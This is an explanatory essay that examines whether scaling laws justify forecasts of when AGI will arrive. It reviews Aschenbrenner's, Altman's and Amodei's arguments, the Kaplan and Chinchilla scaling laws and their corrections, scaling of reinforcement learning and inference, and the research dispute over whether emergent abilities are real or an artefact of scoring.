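# Do scaling discoveries justify forecasts of when AGI will arrive?

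## What does it mean to say that scaling shows AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Scaling means making AI models bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. Research since 2017 has found that models improve in regular ways as developers scale them. Many people, including the heads of two leading AI companies, take this as a reason to expect AGI soon. Others respond that extrapolating from past progress to a date is speculation.

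### Models, loss and benchmarks

The AI models at issue are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To train it, developers run text through the model, compare its probabilities with the word that actually followed, and adjust each parameter slightly to make that word more likely. They repeat this across trillions of words.

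The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For a single word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came up, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average this over text that they kept out of training. No model can get the average to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and the lowest possible average is called the irreducible loss.

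Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). These numbers are so large that people in the field use orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, two is a factor of 100, and half of one is a factor of about 3.

People choose a model for what it can do rather than for its loss, and researchers measure what it can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner traces progress on the MATH benchmark, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. They solved half by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. For comparison, a computer science PhD student who did not much like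 mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad had scored 90%.

### Timelines, and how far the definition moves them

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A careful forecaster gives a probability for each date, because a single year doesn't show how confident they are. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, did roughly this in *Will scaling work?* (December 2023). He put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% on language models and anything much like them never getting there.

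The forecasts of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, show the difference between a date and a distribution. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI would probably match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. He put the chance of it within ten years at 90%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. A headline with only the first estimate would give a different impression of his view than one with only the second.

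A forecast can depend even more on how AGI is defined than on who makes the forecast. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. The median year by which they gave even odds of this was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers checked. Deployment could account for some of the gap, but 69 years seems too long a delay if machines can already do every task better than people.

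Both dates had moved sharply within a year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. In AI Impacts' next survey, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward again, to 2042. By comparison, Sarma and colleagues note that framing the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even with the same definition. They also warn against attributing all disagreement to how people use words, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

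The people who expect AGI soonest do not share a definition either. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Three Observations* (2025) and uses it to mean roughly a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Aschenbrenner's AGI must be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, but robotics may come later, and law or regulation may delay its use in medicine. He thinks this narrower target is enough, because automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems. Someone could accept his date for that system and still think that the full automation of labour is many decades away.

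### The argument in its own words

The central claim of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He reaches this conclusion by what he calls counting the OOMs, or orders of magnitude. OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside the essays.

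He starts from OpenAI's models. GPT-2, from 2019, could put together a few plausible sentences, and he likens it to a preschooler. He likens GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student, though he concedes that the comparison with children is highly imperfect. He then identifies three things that contributed to the improvement.

One factor is physical compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Over the longer run, the training compute of leading systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. Algorithms also improved. If a better method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, Aschenbrenner counts that as a tenfold gain. He estimates that these gains have added another half order of magnitude a year over the long run. Effective compute is physical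 compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms, so their orders of magnitude add.

Aschenbrenner calls the remaining ingredient "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people get more out of a model they already have. Examples include letting the model reason step by step before it answers and giving it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. With the further training it had at release it scored 20%, and with later training, tools and surrounding software it scored nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner does not convert unhobbling into orders of magnitude for his total, but he thinks its contribution is roughly as large as each of the others.

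| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's forecast, GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 3.5 to 4 orders | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 orders | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent that works like a remote colleague |

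So four more years should bring about another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, and with it another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. A jump of that size from a clever high-school student lands at or beyond the experts in a field. (Half an order a year from each source would give four orders in four years. The best guess of five needs the larger of the two computing clusters that he considers.)

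Aschenbrenner names the ways this could fail. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out" if they found no way around it. Unhobbling might yield expert chatbots and stop there. He used to spread his probability for AGI's arrival over many decades because nobody knows what AGI requires. He now thinks the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute it requires, and the world is passing through those unusually fast. By his estimate, the 2020s will see more than ten, while Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 a decade. He expects growth to slow after the early 2030s, when the size of the economy will limit spending and the easy gains in chips will be gone. Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude therefore concentrates it in this decade. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the scale-up,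 it may be a long way off.

Altman gives a much shorter version in *Three Observations*, where he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Every tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, and if a company's resources grow by a constant factor each year, its models' intelligence rises linearly. Altman gives two reasons why spending ten times as much for each further step could still be worthwhile. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. The economic value of each further step also grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon. He gives no unit for intelligence and no date for AGI. The closest he comes is a remark that anyone in 2035 should be able to draw on the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025.

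Amodei appeals most directly to scaling laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the world will probably get "powerful AI", his preferred term for roughly what others call AGI, if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". He says these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power increases, and that over a decade of evidence supports them. In stricter usage, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Amodei's description is much broader, and the exponential relationship he describes differs from Altman's logarithmic one.

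By autumn he had added another argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. In his most recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He concludes that developers should slow down, and he proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, and Aschenbrenner invests in it, so all three have an interest in being believed, although companies don't usually promote their products by calling for limits on them.

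The opposing view is that scaling laws describe prediction error over the range researchers have tested, and do not establish what a larger model will be able to do or how far off AGI is. Anyone who uses them to predict when AGI will arrive is adding a guess, which is why the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat such projections as speculation.

### The argument in five steps

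Taken apart, the case for AGI soon consists of five claims, and they are claims of different kinds.

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss. This is a measurement. Researchers train models of many sizes, record the loss of each and fit a formula to the results. Patel wrote his essay as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and the Believer's best exhibit here is GPT-4: OpenAI reported that it had predicted aspects of the finished model's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

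2. Lower loss brings new abilities. This is an inference, from a quantity that researchers measure during training to the things people want a model to do. The Believer's reasoning is that good prediction demands understanding. To predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, a model has to have picked up the gene-centred view of evolution; to continue a new short story, it needs some grasp of the characters' psychology.

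3. Measured abilities rise steadily over time. This is a measurement too, with calendar years along the bottom of the graph where a scaling law has compute, and it takes in whatever changed over those years, better algorithms and tools included. Amodei had this sort of curve in mind when he wrote, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Glenn Lockwood, who excerpts the passage on his website, comments that this reinterprets the scaling laws, much as people reinterpreted Moore's law to keep it alive.

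4. The rise will continue. This is an extrapolation. Patel's Believer makes it in its barest form: a trend that has held over the last eight orders of magnitude should hold over the next eight. Altman supports it with an economic reason, that the returns will keep the money coming. Amodei's is that AI has begun to speed up the work of making AI.

5. The rise reaches AGI by a given date. This rests on an assumption about how high up the scale AGI sits. No experiment has supplied that height, because nobody has yet built a system that all sides accept as AGI and read off its position. Aschenbrenner fills the gap with his ladder of schoolchildren, on which one more jump leads to the expert. Patel places the mark at the irreducible loss: a model that predicted text as well as anything can would, he thinks, be clever enough to automate most cognitive labour.

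## What did the scaling laws establish?

The first of the five steps, that more training compute lowers a model's loss, has the best evidence. Most of that evidence comes from three studies published between 2017 and 2022.

### From Baidu to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu varied the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took subsets of a large dataset, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two or three orders of magnitude. They then searched for the model size that did best on each subset.

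The errors followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this gives a straight line whose slope is the exponent of the power law. For language models that predicted whole words, the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data lowered the loss by 4 or 5%. For image classification it was about −0.31, so doubling the data cut the error rate by almost a fifth. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean much faster improvement, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured exponents were so small. Better model designs lowered the line without changing its slope.

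The researchers' language models did worse than the line predicted when trained on the largest portions of the data. The researchers attributed this to poor training settings, and after more tuning the models' results fell on the line or just above it. A scaling law therefore describes what well-run training achieves. This makes it harder to refute than it looks, because a developer whose model misses the line can always suspect that the training was at fault.

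In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and added compute to the factors they varied. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text. The loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors weren't limiting the model. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used in the best way, lowered it by about 11%. The model's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it would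 have to do so before the loss reached zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. It suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much data. Over the next two years, the largest models grew from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but developers trained nearly all of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

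Kaplan and colleagues' advice to increase model size faster than data turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. They therefore underestimated how well models can do with less data, which contributed to their advice. Many of their models were also very small,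 and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curves slightly, so projections from small models differ from projections from larger ones.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents, and scored higher on nearly every benchmark. They warned that some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, and that they had only two large runs to compare.

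### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

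Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The table starts with Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by ten three times, with parameters and data growing by the same factor each time.

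| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the gap between the model's loss and the irreducible loss, and in that sense the returns are steady on a logarithmic scale. The absolute gains shrink, from 0.07 to 0.05 to 0.04, and each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. If cost is proportional to compute, a dollar spent on the second tenfold increase lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much as a dollar spent on the first.

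The formula also shows how much a better method can reduce loss. It predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's mix of parameters and data, and 1.94 for Chinchilla's on about the same compute. Changing the mix therefore lowers the predicted loss by almost 0.06 before rounding, nearly as much as using ten times the compute would.

### How far the predictions reach

A fitted curve has to predict training runs that weren't used to fit it. The most impressive published example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.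 GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted.

Four orders of magnitude is a very long way to extrapolate, and few forecasts in any field do as well. But outsiders cannot check much of OpenAI's claim. The company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and its graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also published the prediction together with the result, so they cannot tell whether it made other predictions that failed.

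Chinchilla's formula has held up less well than its advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI extracted data from the original graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the curve to 240 of the points. They found that the published constants did not fit the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required over 600,000 training runs, but they probably had fewer than 500.

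The refitted formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. This matches Chinchilla and the two other methods in the original paper, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice to scale parameters and data together. The correction therefore supports the main finding, but it changes the constants considerably. With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it by 0.05 to 1.92. The old constants predicted a drop of 0.07.

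The estimate of the irreducible loss also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82. Under the old constants, a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.81, slightly below the new minimum for any model. This is a problem for Patel's suggestion that AGI lies near the irreducible loss, because a better fit to the same experiments reduced Chinchilla's estimated distance from that point by more than a third.

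Researchers are also still revising the shape of the curve. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on one collection of training runs, predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of Chinchilla's formula. For the most distant predictions from the full collection, the two formulas were almost equally accurate. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Without one, the only reason to expect the curve to continue is that it has continued so far.

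Each law is also specific to the text that researchers fitted it on. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models on six datasets, some all code and others with hardly any. They could convert the curve for one dataset into the curve for another and predict the loss of models trained with 20 times the compute. But when a model was trained on ordinary web text, further improvement on that text eventually did little to improve its predictions of code. Loss also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, so a loss of 1.94 for one model may not be comparable with a loss of 1.86 for another.

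### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The classic laws cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A forecast that relies on scaling is therefore sound only if performance also improves predictably with this kind of compute.

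Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time on the question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. Their measure was the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A power law fitted it poorly, so they used an S-shaped curve:

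R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A and B mean different things here than in Hoffmann's formula. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is how steeply the pass rate climbs. If B were 1, a model with ten times C_mid would have made 91% of the total gain, and another tenfold increase in compute would only raise that to 99%.

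With their best recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the run's performance up to 100,000. This extrapolates by only a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's loss prediction covered a factor of ten thousand. The ceiling for this recipe was a pass rate of about 61%. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and the ceiling also depends on the choice of method, so 61% is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Without that change, more compute would mostly have brought the pass rate closer to 52%.

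Work from 2026 makes these curves look useful but less dependable than the ones for pretraining:

- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to get close to it, which is exactly when a forecast is no longer needed. It also reports that a model's pretraining loss predicts how well the model does after reinforcement learning, so the older laws keep some of their value.
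- *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found power laws for the best model size, batch size and learning rate at a given amount of compute. These help a developer plan a run.
- Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared S-shaped curves with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. How well either predicted the later part of a run depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject of the test.

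Cheng and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with first-attempt pass rates, which can rise whether success over many attempts rises or falls. After reinforcement learning, their models often solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. The training had apparently made the models better at using approaches they already had, at the expense of rarer ones that some problems needed. But on a task called BoxNet, which one model had rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

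Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question (inference compute). *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the compute per question and then levels off. It levels off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on easy school mathematics, and at much higher compute on competition mathematics. According to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the size of problem that a model can handle grows as a power law in its number of parameters.

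There is probably no single scaling law for inference compute. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, produce many answers and take a vote, or search through partial solutions, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that these methods differ too much to share a single compute axis. Longer answers also add a cost to every question, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and spreads that cost over every user.

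### Why the law has no date and no ability in it

Hoffmann's formula predicts loss from parameters and tokens, not time. With the published constants, it gives a loss of 1.86 for a model with 221 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, regardless of when the model is trained. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, going from Chinchilla's compute to that model's takes two years. At a tenth of that pace it takes twenty, and the scaling law is equally correct in both cases. To get a date, a forecaster also has to predict money, chips and data.

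Amodei's claim that powerful AI will probably arrive if the scaling laws hold for another year or two combines two separate questions. Experiments can show that a law holds for another factor of ten in compute, but how many years that increase takes depends on companies and their suppliers. He also describes the laws as predicting an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities, but the formula predicts ever smaller reductions in loss as compute grows exponentially. He could still be right about capabilities if small reductions in loss bring large gains in what a model can do, but showing that would require other evidence.

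The formula predicts a model's average loss over many tokens. When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.6%. This average doesn't show whether the model improved at punctuation or at chemistry. Models trained with similar compute can differ widely in how well they reason or follow instructions, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) concludes that developers can't use the standard laws to determine what performance a given compute budget will produce. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's loss and some of its coding results, but that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

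## Does a lower loss tell us which abilities a model will have?

The next step in the argument is to infer new abilities from a lower loss. The evidence for this step is much weaker than the evidence for the scaling laws, and researchers disagree about whether some abilities appear suddenly or only seem to.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases from earlier work in which larger models could do something that smaller ones could not. They call such abilities emergent and say that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. As training compute increases, the score stays at the level of guessing for several orders of magnitude and then climbs steeply.

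On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP for a similar jump. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

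These thresholds depend on how developers design and train the models. In one study, further training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Another group soon got smaller models with a different design to follow instructions for new tasks.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example. GPT-3's developers thought its design might be the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3. Flat performance at chance was therefore poor evidence that scaling would not help,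 and it did not indicate how much compute the task would take.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

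| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the whole table, but the share of perfect answers barely rises until the model gets about 80% of tokens right, and then it rises rapidly. If the loss on each token of the answer is L, the chance of a perfect answer of n tokens is e^(−nL), so the rise starts at a lower loss when answers are longer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a model that gets 99% of tokens right still fails nearly two times in three, and it needs to get 99.9% right to succeed nine times in ten.

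Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, so its developers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, so the formula is only an approximation. They tested its predictions on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores on the longer answers jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correcting. After they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model produced perfect answers more often than chance.

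They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports used one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

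Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance. They objected that researchers can't work out from this how large a model has to be before its score rises, and the objection still holds. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the accuracy per token of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a small error in that prediction can make the forecast score badly wrong. If the researcher predicts 95% accuracy per token and the model reaches 93%, it gets 48% of ten-token answers right instead of 60%.

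The researcher also has to know the right metric in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics for tasks where others had already seen a jump. The harsh metric is often the one that matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI chose a smooth metric, the average logarithm of the pass rate, and assumed that it would approach zero as a power law in compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Four of the others were almost as good, but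 GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts, so it cannot predict abilities that the smaller models lack. Even a clear trend can mislead. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far such predictions reach. The researchers fitted a forecasting method without the results of Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then used it to predict that model's pass rate on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful only if they drew on models within about two orders of magnitude of Pythia-12B's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate across three orders of magnitude and its loss across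 four. Aschenbrenner's best guess is that effective compute will grow by five orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, partly through better algorithms, which a curve fitted to one training method doesn't cover.

Predictions are much better for averages over many tasks than for single tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They predicted loss from compute and then the error rate from the loss, using this formula:

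Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers and L is the loss. The researchers fitted the constants ε, k and γ to the data. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula is the same as in the ten-token example. The table shows the difference between the largest model's predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate. The researchers made these predictions with a twentieth of the compute.

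| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

A predicted average can be almost exactly right even when the predictions for individual tasks are far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The figures for the average are also less impressive than they look, because Gadre and colleagues included only the 17 tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least ten percentage points. The error for RedPajama also rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when they left one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the second fit.

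In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. On 18 of them (39%), plotting the score against a simple transformation of the loss gave close to a straight line. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, followed an S-shaped curve, was too noisy, or showed no trend. They also point to later work in which some jumps remained after the metric was changed, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't cover every case.

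The 39% depends on the models and tasks in this experiment, so it isn't a general success rate. Some of the tasks may be too hard for models this small. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, another group found no trend because their models' losses were too similar, but Gadre and colleagues found one over a wider range of losses. On CommonsenseQA, the other group found a clean trend, while Gadre and colleagues found an irregular one. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Anyone relying on such a trend has to check it for their own models and their own version of the test.

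*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's scores on tasks. The network learned from 144 training runs, with scores on 66 tasks at many points in each. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and predicts the rest. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Logistic curves, which are S-shaped and convert loss into accuracy, were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss.

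A version of the network given only earlier scores, without losses, also beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten benchmarks that the researchers list separately. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the logistic curves didn't use the new run's early scores. But it suggests that a model's average loss is a worse guide to its future scores than the scores it already has. On MMLU, the logistic curves had an error of 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from guessing the average score in the training data. The network is probably most useful for deciding whether to continue a training run. It can't forecast the scores of a model that nobody has begun to train, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters.

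### When the same loss means the same abilities

Some of this disorder comes from comparing models that were trained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports a much tidier relationship among models with the same training data. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Small-Scale Experiments*, such models have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or the way they divide text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues mostly assume this in their own study, but they checked it on several easy tasks with two versions of the transformer, and both followed the same trend.

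This is compatible with irregular progress on single tasks. Two models with the same loss can have the same score even if the score jumps or falls as the loss improves further. The finding therefore helps developers compare designs. If a new design needs half as much compute to reach a given loss, it also needs half as much to reach the abilities that go with that loss, whatever they are. Forecasting AGI requires knowing which abilities go with losses that no model has reached. A forecast also has to cover several generations of models, and developers change the training data between generations.

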